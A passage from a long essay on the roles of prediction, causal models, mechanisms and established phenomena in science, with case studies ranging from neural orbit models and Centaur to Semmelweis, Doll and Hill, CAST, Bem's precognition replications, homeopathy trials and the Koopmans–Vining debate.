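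Vafa and colleagues then trained the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

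The test was harsh in one respect, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, and the network could learn very little about mass from positions when a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit. That does not explain the formulas that leave out distance. A formula-finding program may also return a strange formula whenever the predictions are poor, so the five formulas are not necessarily five laws inside the network. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves as if it used different rules for different samples.

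A network can do better if its designers build some of the physics into it. In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a network, trained it on orbits, and recovered Newton's law of gravity from it.

The transformer still predicts orbits accurately, as Kepler did without understanding gravity. Its failure shows that success at one task is poor evidence of the knowledge needed for another, even when a physicist could do both with the same few equations.

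### Predicting people

Psychologists have had a similar argument about Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' own models. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, such as from spaceships to magic carpets.

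Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues called Centaur a model without a theory. They pointed out that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people typically manage about seven. Centaur is therefore unlikely to work the way human memory does, even when its answers match people's.

Centaur does not explain anything by itself, but it can help people who are looking for an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products that experts had rated. The researchers started with a simple strategy that people might be using, looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the strategy did not, and revised the strategy to account for them. The revised strategy was still simple and predicted about as well as Centaur. Without Centaur, it would have been hard to tell whether the first strategy's errors came from a flaw in the strategy or from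 randomness in people's choices.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Cox had said that prediction in new conditions needs some understanding of the process. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They consider an agent, a person or a program, that makes a decision and gets a score. Its regret is how far its average score falls short of the best possible. Somebody then causes a distribution shift by intervening in the world, and tells the agent what has changed. They prove that if the agent's regret stays low under a large enough set of such shifts, one can use its decisions alone to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. For small regrets, the error in the model grows in proportion to the regret, and with no regret the model is exact.

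An agent's decisions can reveal causes. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether a volunteer's blood pressure is healthy, without seeing the volunteer. If every volunteer got a cat, 80% would have healthy blood pressure. Researchers give a randomly chosen share of the volunteers, q, a drug that always makes blood pressure unhealthy, and give everyone else a cat. The share with healthy blood pressure is then 0.8 × (1 − q). A perfect agent will bet on "healthy" until that share falls below one half, which happens when q passes 37.5%.

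Someone who did not know the 80% figure could find it by raising q until the agent changed its bet. This would happen at q = 37.5%, and 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 80%. The researchers could then take everyone's cats away and repeat the procedure. If the agent now changed its bet at about q = 16.7%, the share without cats would be 0.5 / (1 − 0.167) = 60%. The agent's bets would show that cats raise the share by 20 percentage points, although nobody had asked it about causes.

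The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must do well after interventions on every variable in its environment, including those it cannot observe, and after random mixtures of interventions.
- Its decision must not change the variables that determine its score. A bet on blood pressure meets this condition, but prescribing a drug does not. Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax it.
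- The best decision must depend on the state of the world, since an agent that should always do the same thing has nothing to learn.
- There are exceptions in which the numbers happen to hide a cause, but they have measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

Pearl's supporters can use this result to argue that an agent cannot adapt to so many changes without causal knowledge. Their opponents can reply that nobody has to give the agent a causal model beforehand, because it may acquire one through training. But the training has to contain the necessary information. An agent that has only seen that cat owners have lower blood pressure cannot tell Model A from Model B, and Richens and Everitt stress that it will be unable to adapt, however it was built.

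They also think the theorem offers a way to understand black boxes, because one could extract a causal model from any agent that was capable and robust enough. That may be difficult in practice, since it would require finding out what the agent would do after a huge number of interventions. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent stores its causal knowledge in a recognisable form, only that its decisions contain the information.

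None of the systems described above has been shown to be that robust. The orbit network failed when its task changed, and Centaur's memory is nothing like a person's. DeepMind's hurricane model has an excellent record on real storms, which is enough for people who want to know where next week's storm will land. To know how the storm would change if somebody cooled the Gulf of Mexico by two degrees, they would need evidence that the model can also predict the effects of interventions.

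## Should a finding be believed when no known mechanism could produce it?

Meteorologists can't explain how DeepMind's model forecasts hurricanes, but nothing they know about the atmosphere implies it should fail. The cat survey is similar. Nobody knows the mechanism, meaning the parts and processes, by which cats might lower blood pressure, but nothing in biology rules one out. Now suppose researchers toss coins to decide which volunteers get a cat, and blood pressure falls a week before the toss in the volunteers who will get one. This finding also has no known mechanism, but it conflicts with a great deal of well-tested physics.

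Not knowing what mechanism could produce a finding is a weak reason to reject it, because people do not know most mechanisms. Good evidence that no such mechanism exists is a much stronger reason.

### Childbed fever in Vienna

Semmelweis's suspicion about the autopsy room fitted the difference between the two maternity clinics, because doctors and students worked in the first, and midwives, who did not attend autopsies, worked in the second. In May 1847 he had the staff of the first clinic start washing their hands in a chlorine solution. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the clinic's death rates from his monthly figures:

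| Period | Deaths in the first clinic | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | 2,117 of 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | 75 of 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | 57 of 312 | 18.3% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 (chlorine washing) | 122 of 6,189 | 2.0% |

At the old rate, about 700 women would have died in the last period instead of 122.

The fall in deaths in November 1846 is consistent with Semmelweis's explanation, even though nobody was washing their hands yet. Another doctor, Breit, had just replaced him as first assistant, and Breit and his students rarely attended autopsies. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis, who regularly dissected the women who had died, came back.

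Most leading doctors rejected Semmelweis's conclusion. They blamed childbed fever on bad air or on atmospheric and cosmic influences, and he was asking them to give up both theories about thirty years before germ theory could replace them. Stang and colleagues add that he put off publishing his full account until 1861, wrote at tedious length and insulted his opponents. The first published results were also unimpressive. According to *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, they covered seven months, and mortality had gone up in three of them. Even in those months, it was less than half the old rate.

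Semmelweis did propose a mechanism. His colleague Jacob Kolletschka had died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the mothers' bodies. Semmelweis concluded that "cadaverous particles" had killed them all. His colleagues didn't believe in the particles, but they could have washed their hands anyway. Washing took little effort, and the figures were strong evidence that it worked.

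### Smoking and lung cancer

*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 hospital patients who had lung cancer with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other diseases. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 men with other diseases. Chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a million.

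Doll and Hill's interviewers usually knew which patients were supposed to have lung cancer, and might have pressed them harder about cigarettes. But 209 patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it, and their recorded smoking habits were like those of the other patients without the disease. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer. They wrote "we have no evidence" about what in the smoke was responsible, though they wondered about arsenic from insecticides.

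Later studies followed people over time. Burney (1959), the US surgeon general, described one in which the death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers.

The most eminent sceptic was Ronald Fisher, who had invented much of modern statistics. Fisher (1959), in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, did not object that the mechanism was missing. He objected that two other causal models would explain the same correlation:

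```
Doll and Hill:         smoking  →  lung cancer

Fisher's first model:  smoking  ←  early stage of lung cancer

Fisher's second model: smoking  ←  genes  →  lung cancer
```

R. A. Fisher offered two other explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer. One was that irritation from an unnoticed early cancer makes people want to smoke. The other was that the same genes incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, and for this he had some evidence from German twins. Smoking habits clearly differed in 12 of 51 pairs of identical twins but in 16 of 31 pairs of fraternal twins, which suggests that genes affect whether and what people smoke. Fisher also cited a finding that patients with lung cancer were less likely than others to inhale, and wrote mockingly that anyone who believed smoking caused cancer should also believe that inhaling protected against it.

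The main reply was *Smoking and lung cancer* by Jerome Cornfield, William Haenszel and colleagues, published in 1959 and reprinted in 2009. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by R. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the gene, then the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is

(1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1)).

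This is always less than p₁/p₀, however large R is. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that the actual ratio was about 9 for smokers in general and about 60 for heavy smokers. So the gene would have to be more than 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers, and fewer than one non-smoker in 60 could have it. Nobody could suggest a plausible candidate. Fisher's own data make such a gene harder to believe in, because they include pairs of identical twins in which one smoked cigarettes and the other did not smoke at all.

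Cornfield and colleagues answered Fisher without knowing how smoke causes cancer, although they did review animal experiments. Tobacco companies emphasized the missing mechanism more than Fisher had, insisting for decades that statistics could not prove causation and that scientists needed to learn more about how cancer starts. A smoker who wanted a detailed mechanism before quitting would have waited until 1996, 46 years after Doll and Hill's paper, when researchers showed that a chemical in smoke damages a tumour-suppressing gene, p53, at the places where lung tumours often have mutations.

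### A mechanism that misled doctors

In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs such as encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors whose hearts produced many extra beats. These patients were more likely than other survivors to die suddenly, and the drugs suppressed extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation on patients in whom the drugs had already been seen to work as intended, in the sense that their extra beats had become rarer. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for encainide and flecainide in 1991, after the patients had been in the trial for ten months on average:

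| Group | Patients | Deaths from irregular heartbeat | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 755 | 43 | 63 (8.3%) |
| Placebo | 743 | 16 | 26 (3.5%) |

The cardiologists were right that extra beats were a bad sign and that the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could also set off a different, fatal rhythm, especially in a damaged heart. To predict a drug's total effect from its mechanism, a doctor has to know every important way the drug affects the outcome, and the cardiologists had left one out. The trial counted deaths, so it would have detected the harm even if its organisers had known nothing about heart rhythms.

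### Results that ought to be impossible

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show precognition, the ability to sense future events. In the first, students saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side at random after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right in 828 of 1,560 trials, or 53.1% (p = 0.01).

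For a student to do this, a random choice would have to affect a guess she had already made. Nobody can calculate the odds that physicists are so wrong about time, but suppose they are one in a million. By the prior-odds rule, a significant result multiplies those odds by 16, which raises them to about 1 in 62,500. A reader can therefore accept that Bem reported his data honestly and still be almost certain that precognition doesn't exist.

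However, Bem had eight significant results out of nine. If each success multiplied the odds by 16 and the one failure divided them by about 5, the odds would be 900 to 1 in favour of precognition. In *Feeling the future*, Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues (2016) later combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and found a tiny effect with a p-value of about one in ten billion. A sceptic who relies only on low prior odds should have accepted precognition by then.

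The better reply is that 16 is too high, because psychologists can choose their analyses after seeing the data and leave failures unpublished. If this lets a false hypothesis pass 60% of the time, each success multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and Bem's nine experiments together raise them from one in a million to about one in 200,000. As *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* recounts, Bem had used the same procedures as many other social psychologists. His results worried people who had no interest in precognition, because if those procedures could produce evidence for an effect that didn't exist, they could have done so in other studies too.

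The sceptic's explanation can be tested, even if a believer objects that it assumes what the sceptic wants to prove. If bias produced the effect, removing the bias should remove it. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reported three registered attempts to repeat another of Bem's experiments. All three failed, but they had only 150 participants between them. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger test of the first experiment, with a design that 15 believers in Bem's interpretation and 14 opponents had agreed on beforehand. The experimenters had to send in videos showing that they could follow the procedure, and the software posted the guesses to a public website as they came in. In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, 49.89% of guesses were correct.

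Two years later, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, ran three more replications online:

| Study | Trials with erotic pictures | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

The first study found no precognition, but the guesses were wrong slightly more often than expected by chance. Walleczek and colleagues therefore predicted a difference from 50% in the second study, and they found one (p = 0.013). A researcher studying something ordinary might well have stopped there, because a surprising pattern had held up in new data. Walleczek and colleagues ran a third study, and the pattern disappeared. Over all three studies, 49.87% of guesses were correct, which is within the range expected by chance.

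### What homeopathy trials measure

Homeopaths often dilute a substance a hundredfold thirty times in a row, leaving one part in 10⁶⁰. A litre of water contains only about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so a bottle of the remedy almost certainly holds none of the original substance. Yet *Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of non-individualised homeopathic treatment*, a 2017 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others), found a small, statistically significant benefit over placebo. The benefit was not significant in the three trials rated as reliable.

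Simple corrections don't always remove such effects. *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment*, a 2023 review of meta-analyses, found that homeopathy's benefit stayed significant when researchers adjusted only for unpublished trials or excluded only the smaller trials. The two meta-analyses restricted to larger, better-designed trials found no significant difference from placebo.

Ioannidis's *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* describes a "null field", in which there is nothing to discover and the average effect that researchers report measures only their bias. Homeopathy may be such a field. A team led by the psychologist Edgar Erdfelder estimated how many homeopathy trials were published only because their results were statistically significant. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated benefit to 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero, according to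 the University of Marburg's *New publication about null effects* (2024).

If accepted methods can make an ineffective remedy look effective, they can also exaggerate the benefits of a real drug. In 2005, as *Against all odds* describes, Aijing Shang and colleagues compared 110 homeopathy trials with 110 matched trials of conventional medicine. In both groups, smaller trials tended to report larger benefits, and Discover's *Are We All Homeopaths Now?* called this bad news for conventional medicine too. But in the larger, better trials alone, conventional treatments still reduced the odds of a bad outcome by 42%, while homeopathic ones reduced them by 12%, which was not statistically significant.

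Estimates of bias based on homeopathy trials are probably too high for the rest of medicine. BMJ's *Many unregistered published trials; main outcome changed in quarter of those registered* reports that homeopathy researchers have often left trials unregistered and sometimes changed the main outcome of those they registered. Researchers who register their trials and keep to their main outcomes should produce fewer false positives, though Bem's precognition results suggest that a field can produce many with ordinary research practices.

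### Does medicine need both kinds of evidence?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that to establish a cause in medicine, researchers normally need both statistical evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism connecting them. Philosophers call this the Russo–Williamson thesis.

Requiring a known mechanism conflicts with the usual rankings in evidence-based medicine, a movement that has urged doctors since the early 1990s to rely on systematic evidence about patients. These rankings put randomized trials near the top and reasoning from mechanisms at or near the bottom. The philosopher Jeremy Howick argued in 2011 that most such reasoning deserves little trust, because people seldom know the whole mechanism, and the unknown part may reverse the result. CAST is the standard example. Doctors have also been right to use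 treatments that they couldn't explain. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since 1846, and nobody yet fully understands how they work.

CAST, however, is consistent with the thesis. The cardiologists had a mechanism but no statistical evidence that the drugs saved lives, so Russo and Williamson would not have counted the benefit as established either. Anaesthetics are a harder case for the thesis. Defenders can answer that the thesis requires evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. But a large, well-run trial is already evidence that some mechanism exists, as Williamson accepts. If that is enough, the thesis adds little to what evidence-based medicine requires.

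The thesis that science needs a causal model first is more useful when there is evidence against a mechanism than when no mechanism is known. Someone who looks only at trials has to take a significant result for homeopathy as seriously as one for a new antibiotic. Science-Based Medicine's *Plausibility bias* argues that this is a mistake because homeopathy's prior odds are so low. Evidence-based medicine could accept this argument without requiring a known mechanism for everything else.

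Gelman has a different reason for wanting to know how treatments work. In *Is science a special kind of storytelling?*, he writes that treating a remedy as a black box would be fine if researchers regularly tested wonder-pills, but that most effects vary a lot between people and situations. Hand-washing in Vienna came close to being a wonder-pill. When a treatment helps some patients and harms others, a doctor needs to know what makes the difference, and knowing the mechanism may help her find out.

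Semmelweis's case is awkward for Russo and Williamson's thesis. If Kolletschka's autopsy counts as evidence of a mechanism, Semmelweis had met both requirements by 1847, and his critics were wrong by that standard too. If it doesn't count, his claim was not yet established, and doctors were right to wait for germ theory before accepting it. But they would still have been wrong not to wash their hands, because whether to act depends on the consequences of being mistaken, and washing needlessly took a few minutes.

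### Eating grass for a cold

Deutsch argues that most predictions without an explanation aren't worth testing. His example in *The Theory of Everything*, a chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. The theory is easy to test, but nobody has tested it, and Deutsch thinks people are right to presume it false. Someone could also propose 1.1 kilograms of grass, or a kilogram of hay, and researchers can't test all of the infinitely many theories like these. He concludes that they should test only theories that promise to explain something better than existing theories do.

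Deutsch (2016) adds in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* that, strictly speaking, no prediction can exist without some explanation. To test a theory, researchers have to know which other variables could spoil the experiment, and that takes some explanation. This is true, but it concerns background assumptions. A randomized trial of grass as a cold treatment would need no assumption about what grass does to a cold.

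Researchers need some way to choose among endless possibilities, as Deutsch says, but an explanation is not the only way. A commenter on *Book Review*, a LessWrong post about Deutsch's later work, pointed out that the grass cure lacks evidence as well as an explanation. The commenter added that our ancestors had many practices that worked although nobody could explain them. If a survey found that people who ate grass got over their colds in half the time, a trial would be worth running.

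Semmelweis's hand-washing passes Deutsch's test because he could explain it with the particles. But before that, he had noticed that women in the first clinic gave birth on their backs and women in the second on their sides, and he had the first clinic change to the side position. As far as Stang and colleagues report, he had no theory of how a woman's position could cause a fever, and he tried the change because position seemed to be the only important difference between the clinics. It didn't help, but it was sensible to try while one woman in nine was dying.

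He might have had better luck with the same approach, first noticing that only the first clinic's staff attended autopsies and then keeping them away from corpses for a few months to see what happened. Breit had more or less done this already by staying out of the autopsy room, and deaths had fallen by more than half.

Deutsch could reply that the gap between the clinics was itself a reason to look for a new explanation, since the prevailing theories couldn't account for it. In his 2016 paper he does count an unexplained regularity as a problem for existing theories. Semmelweis reasoned this way when he argued that bad air could not explain why one clinic was so much deadlier than the one next door. But this means the table of deaths gave doctors good reason to doubt their explanations even though nobody could explain it.

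## Does a young science need theories first or established facts first?

A century after Semmelweis worked with figures from two clinics, the American economists Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell had hundreds of statistical series, including pig iron and railroad shares, but no agreed explanation of why economies swing between boom and slump. In *Measuring Business Cycles* (1946), they set out to observe past cycles as closely as possible before trying again to explain them. They marked the peaks and troughs in each series, divided each cycle into stages, and calculated how far the series stood above or below its average at each stage. They could then see, for example, whether orders for freight cars usually picked up before business in general did.

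Koopmans (1947), in *Measurement Without Theory*, compared Burns and Mitchell to Tycho Brahe, who measured the positions of the planets, and to Kepler, who found laws in the measurements. He meant this partly as praise and called their book, *Measuring Business Cycles*, an important contribution to the "Kepler stage" of economics. But he thought economists should work on the Newton stage at the same time. He belonged to the Cowles Commission, a Chicago research institute whose members described the economy with systems of equations. Rutledge Vining, a junior researcher at Mitchell's National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), replied in 1949. Fucidji and Neris, in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell’s Economic Methodology*, describe the exchange in detail and side with Mitchell.

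### Koopmans against Vining

Koopmans argued that economists cannot choose what to measure without some idea of what produces economic fluctuations. Burns and Mitchell had studied seven series intensively, including the interest rate on short-term loans to stockbrokers. They justified the choice in a few lines, saying that theorists stressed these activities and the records went back a long way. Koopmans objected that wide swings in the rate on stockbrokers' loans may not matter if employment stays steady.

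Vining replied that any competent observer has some theoretical framework in mind, and that the issue was what the theory should be about. Koopmans wanted to start from the decisions of consumers, workers and firms, while Vining thought an economy might behave in ways that nobody could deduce from the behaviour of individuals. In his view, economists were still working out what entities they were studying. Koopmans answered that physicists had long managed without molecules, but that economists are the molecules of economic life and can ask one another what they are doing. This is a good reason to use what people know about their own motives, but it doesn't show that such knowledge is enough to explain a slump.

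Koopmans's best argument was about policy. Suppose a statistician records the price of umbrellas and the number sold each month. At a price of p dollars, sellers offer 5p umbrellas. Buyers want 100 − 5p in a dry month and 160 − 5p in a wet one. The price settles where the two amounts are equal:

| Month | Price | Umbrellas sold |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | $10 | 50 |
| Wet | $16 | 80 |

The statistician finds that umbrella sales rise by five for every extra dollar in price, and this will hold as long as buyers and sellers keep behaving as they do. But if the government fixed the price at $16 in a dry month, people would buy only 20 umbrellas, not 80.

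Someone who knows that rain affects buyers but not sellers can learn more from the table. The change from dry to wet months then shows how sellers respond to the price, because only the buyers' behaviour has changed. It doesn't show how buyers respond, since nothing has changed the sellers' behaviour. Economists call this the identification problem. Koopmans concluded that without experiments, economists can measure such relationships only if they first specify which variables enter each one. He wrote that an observed regularity nobody has traced to people's behaviour is "an instrument of unknown reliability". He complained that Burns and Mitchell had studied the economy as if it were a volcano nobody could look into.

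Vining doubted that research at such an early stage should be judged by its usefulness to policymakers. Fucidji and Neris concede that he missed the point, because Koopmans was asking for theories that could predict the effects of a policy. Koopmans was right about this, for the same reason that Claim 2 is true. But Vining also asked what evidence there was that Koopmans's own equations would stay the same when conditions changed, and in 1949 there was very little.

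Koopmans also argued that Burns and Mitchell wasted information by working without an explicit model of chance. They had found that the average cycle often looked like a triangle, with a sharp peak, rather than a smooth wave. The shape mattered because a wave suggests an economy swinging around a natural level, while a triangle suggests one that grows until it hits a limit. But suppose production is level for a year apart from random ups and downs. Anyone looking for the peak will pick a month when chance pushed production up, so the peak will look sharper than it is. Averaging over many cycles doesn't remove this error, because it is in the same direction every time.

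Vining answered that modern methods of testing and estimation were "almost beside the point" while a field was still exploring. The triangles show why that goes too far, since explorers can mistake an effect of their own method for a feature of the economy. But to avoid this mistake, Burns and Mitchell needed a background assumption about random variation, not a theory explaining slumps. Koopmans, in turn, conceded that researchers looking for a hypothesis may not always be able to list the candidates beforehand.

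### What became of the two programmes

The Cowles approach prevailed among economists. By the late 1950s, Mitchell's "institutionalist" school, which stressed habits and institutions, had dwindled to isolated individuals, and by about 1970 the Cowles systems of equations had become standard. But according to Fucidji and Neris, the French econometrician Edmond Malinvaud, who worked in Koopmans's tradition, wrote in 1972 that Vining's defence had been well founded. He argued that economists in the 1940s had known too little about fluctuations to stop looking for regularities, and that the Cowles researchers had not yet produced tangible results.

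Later events supported both men. *T. C. Koopmans Demolishes the Phillips Curve as a Guide to Policy*, a post by the economist David Glasner, applies Koopmans's argument to the observed tendency for inflation to be high when unemployment is low. Some policymakers had hoped to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but in the 1970s both rose. In the same decade, many of the big models built on Koopmans's principles made worse forecasts than simple projections from past data. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that their equations were also unstable, because people change their behaviour when they expect policy to change. Vining had asked about that kind of stability. The NBER still dates the start and end of American recessions using methods descended from Burns and Mitchell's.

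Economists also returned to collecting facts about cycles. In *Business Cycles*, Prescott and his co-author Finn Kydland used a theory of economic growth to decide which facts to report. They found that American prices since the Korean War had tended to be low when output was high, although economists had believed the opposite. In the umbrella market, prices and sales rise together because demand changes. If sellers' costs changed instead, prices and sales would move in opposite directions. Prescott and Kydland therefore took their finding as evidence against theories in which demand drives the cycle. Other economists disputed that inference, but they could check the finding about prices whether or not they accepted the growth theory.

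### Psychology's two diagnoses

Psychologists began a similar argument after many of their findings failed to replicate. In 2015 a large group of researchers reported that they had repeated 100 published studies. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repetitions.

Many psychologists concluded that their facts were unreliable, and called for larger samples and preregistration. Others blamed a lack of theory. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argued in 2019 that without a general framework, psychologists take their hypotheses from intuition and can't tell which results should surprise them. A chemist, by contrast, knows to recheck a result that conflicts with the periodic table. Muthukrishna and Henrich proposed a theory of how genes and culture evolve together as a possible framework.

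Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky, also in 2019, blamed the loose connection between theories and experiments. They wrote that many psychological theories don't imply any particular result and only suggest where to look for supporting effects. Finding an effect then counts for the theory, but failing to find one doesn't count against it, which Meehl had also complained about. Oberauer and Lewandowsky recommended writing theories as mathematical or computational models so that anyone can work out what the theories predict.

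Oude Maatman replied in *Psychology’s Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it* that the main problem is that the data fit too many theories, and that a failed prediction may be due to any of several assumptions. Writing a theory as equations removes neither difficulty. For example, models A and B of the cat survey are both precise, but no survey of their three variables can show which is true. Precision makes it easier, though, to work out which experiment would distinguish them.

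Iris van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio went further in 2021, doubting that even a great many reliable effects would add up to a theory. They wanted psychologists to start by explaining abilities that everyone knows people have, such as learning a language, instead of effects that appear only in a laboratory. This approach also puts facts before theories, but nobody needs an experiment to establish those facts.

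### Data, phenomena and theories

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a fact. In 1988 the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data, phenomena and theories. Data are the records a particular measurement produces. Phenomena are stable, repeatable features of the world that data are evidence for, and theories explain phenomena.

Bogen and Woodward's main example was the melting point of lead. Suppose someone melts five samples and reads 326.9, 327.3, 327.4, 327.8 and 328.1°C. The average is 327.5°C, which matches none of the readings but is a good estimate of the true melting point if the errors are random and as likely to be too high as too low. A theory of how electrons bind lead atoms together may explain why lead melts at that temperature, but it won't explain why the third reading was 327.4. That depends on the thermometer, the sample and perhaps a draught.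 Bogen and Woodward concluded that theories typically explain phenomena and not data.

The distinction shows a weakness in Claim 3, which treats everything unexplained as a collected fact. One cat owner's blood pressure reading is a datum. If cat owners' blood pressure were 5 mmHg lower in survey after survey, that would be a phenomenon, and researchers would have to rule out chance and measurement error to establish it. Kepler's laws and the difference between the Vienna clinics were phenomena in this sense long before anyone could explain them correctly.

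Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, in *The Interplay of Data, Models, and Theories in Machine Learning*, accept the distinction but deny that theories and data are connected only through phenomena. One of their examples is a program that learned a network of causes from genetic data on tumours. Its results divided breast cancers into five groups with different mechanisms and patient outcomes. Norelli and colleagues argue that such a network is a low-level theory because it generalizes and explains. They add that researchers built it from data and can test it against new data without any phenomenon in between.

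Bogen and Woodward could answer that the network predicts the share of patients who will have each outcome, not what will happen to a particular patient, and that a stable share is a phenomenon. Norelli and colleagues also discuss a neural network that detects lung cancer in scans. It could still tell malignant lumps from benign ones when the two groups were matched for size. They call this result explanatory "in a minimal sense", since it shows that something besides size must matter. But nobody can tell from the network what else matters, so the result looks more like a new phenomenon than an explanation of one.

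They have a better case in the philosopher Greg Lusk's example from atmospheric science. Researchers want to know how much of a gas there is at different heights, and they measure which wavelengths of light the air absorbs. Quite different distributions of the gas can produce almost the same measurements, so the researchers use the physics of radiation to calculate what measurements each possible distribution would produce, and compare those with the real ones. Here researchers must derive data from theory to establish the phenomenon. For lead, a thermometer and an average were enough. How much theory researchers need therefore depends on the fact they are trying to establish.

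### The case for phenomena first

*Establishing Psychological Phenomena*, a preprint by Nak and colleagues, applies the three levels to psychology. They argue that psychologists should spend much more of their effort describing and exploring data, and should treat much of their research as an attempt to establish phenomena rather than test theories. In passages that Rubin quotes, they divide this work into detecting a phenomenon and then consolidating it by finding out how reliable and general it is. They call it futile to try "to explain something before knowing whether it actually occurs".

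For example, researchers spent years explaining a supposed link between the serotonin transporter gene, stress and depression before it disappeared in larger samples. People can also explain almost anything. A commenter on *Taking theory more seriously in psychological science*, Jessica's post on Gelman's blog, recalled that the clinical researcher David Sackett used to present a study's results in reverse. Once his audience had settled on an explanation, he apologized for the mistake, gave the real results, and timed how long they took to explain those instead, which was not long.

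Jane Lavelle argued in 2024 that psychology needs more well-established phenomena before it can have well-established theories, and that psychologists should establish these phenomena by observing people in everyday life. In 2021, Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann had given related reasons why good psychological theories are so rare. There are too few robust phenomena to rule out bad theories, and psychologists often don't know whether their questionnaires measure what they are supposed to. Causes are also unusually hard to find in psychology, because it is difficult to change one mental state without changing others. An experimenter who makes people sadder may also make them more tired and less attentive, and can't easily tell which change affected their behaviour.

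Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020), in *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*, noticed that preregistration had exposed the same problem. Psychologists who had to write down exactly what they predicted often found that they could not. To choose a sample size, for example, they needed to know how large an effect their theory implied. Many simply assumed a conventional "medium" effect of half a standard deviation, which requires about 64 people in each of two groups for 80% power. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, a study of that size has only about a 20% chance of detecting it, so failing to detect it provides almost no evidence about the theory.

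Scheel and colleagues say that before a test can be informative, researchers need clear concepts, valid measures, a causal model of how the concepts are related, and some idea of the conditions under which the effect should appear. They also need to check their background assumptions. Suppose a psychologist tests whether people who feel excluded become more sensitive to pain. If she finds no effect, her theory may be wrong, or her procedure may not have made anybody feel excluded. She can tell which if she has already studied the procedure on its own.

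This is a persuasive argument against testing theories before they are ready, but it doesn't quite support putting phenomena before theories. The list includes a causal model, which Scheel and colleagues want researchers to develop before the test, along with the measures.

### Does theory already guide the search?

In his 2026 reply to the phenomena-first proposals, Rubin grants that their supporters accept the need for background assumptions about methods and categories, and want to postpone only explanatory theories. He thinks even this is a mistake. He argues that to know whether a phenomenon is new, researchers have to check that existing theories don't already explain it. To know whether it is real, they have to rule out rival explanations, such as that participants guessed what the experimenter wanted and acted accordingly. And discovering that an effect occurs only in Western countries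 already rules out any mechanism that should work the same way everywhere.

These points show that establishing a phenomenon helps researchers explain it, but not that they need an explanation to begin. A finding can be real even if it is not new. By hiding the purpose of an experiment, a psychologist can rule out the possibility that participants produced the effect by trying to oblige, without any idea what else might cause it.

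Rubin's other argument, that theory can help researchers decide where to look, is stronger. If men report higher self-esteem than women on average, and somebody proposes that this happens only where men have higher status, researchers have a reason to compare situations in which men and women differ in status with situations in which they don't. Without this explanation, they might average over all of them and report a small, unstable difference. Theory guided the search for gravitational waves in the same way. So "phenomena first" is reasonable advice about what to believe, since nobody should trust an explanation of an effect that may not exist, but it is less useful for deciding where to look.

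### Twenty questions with nature

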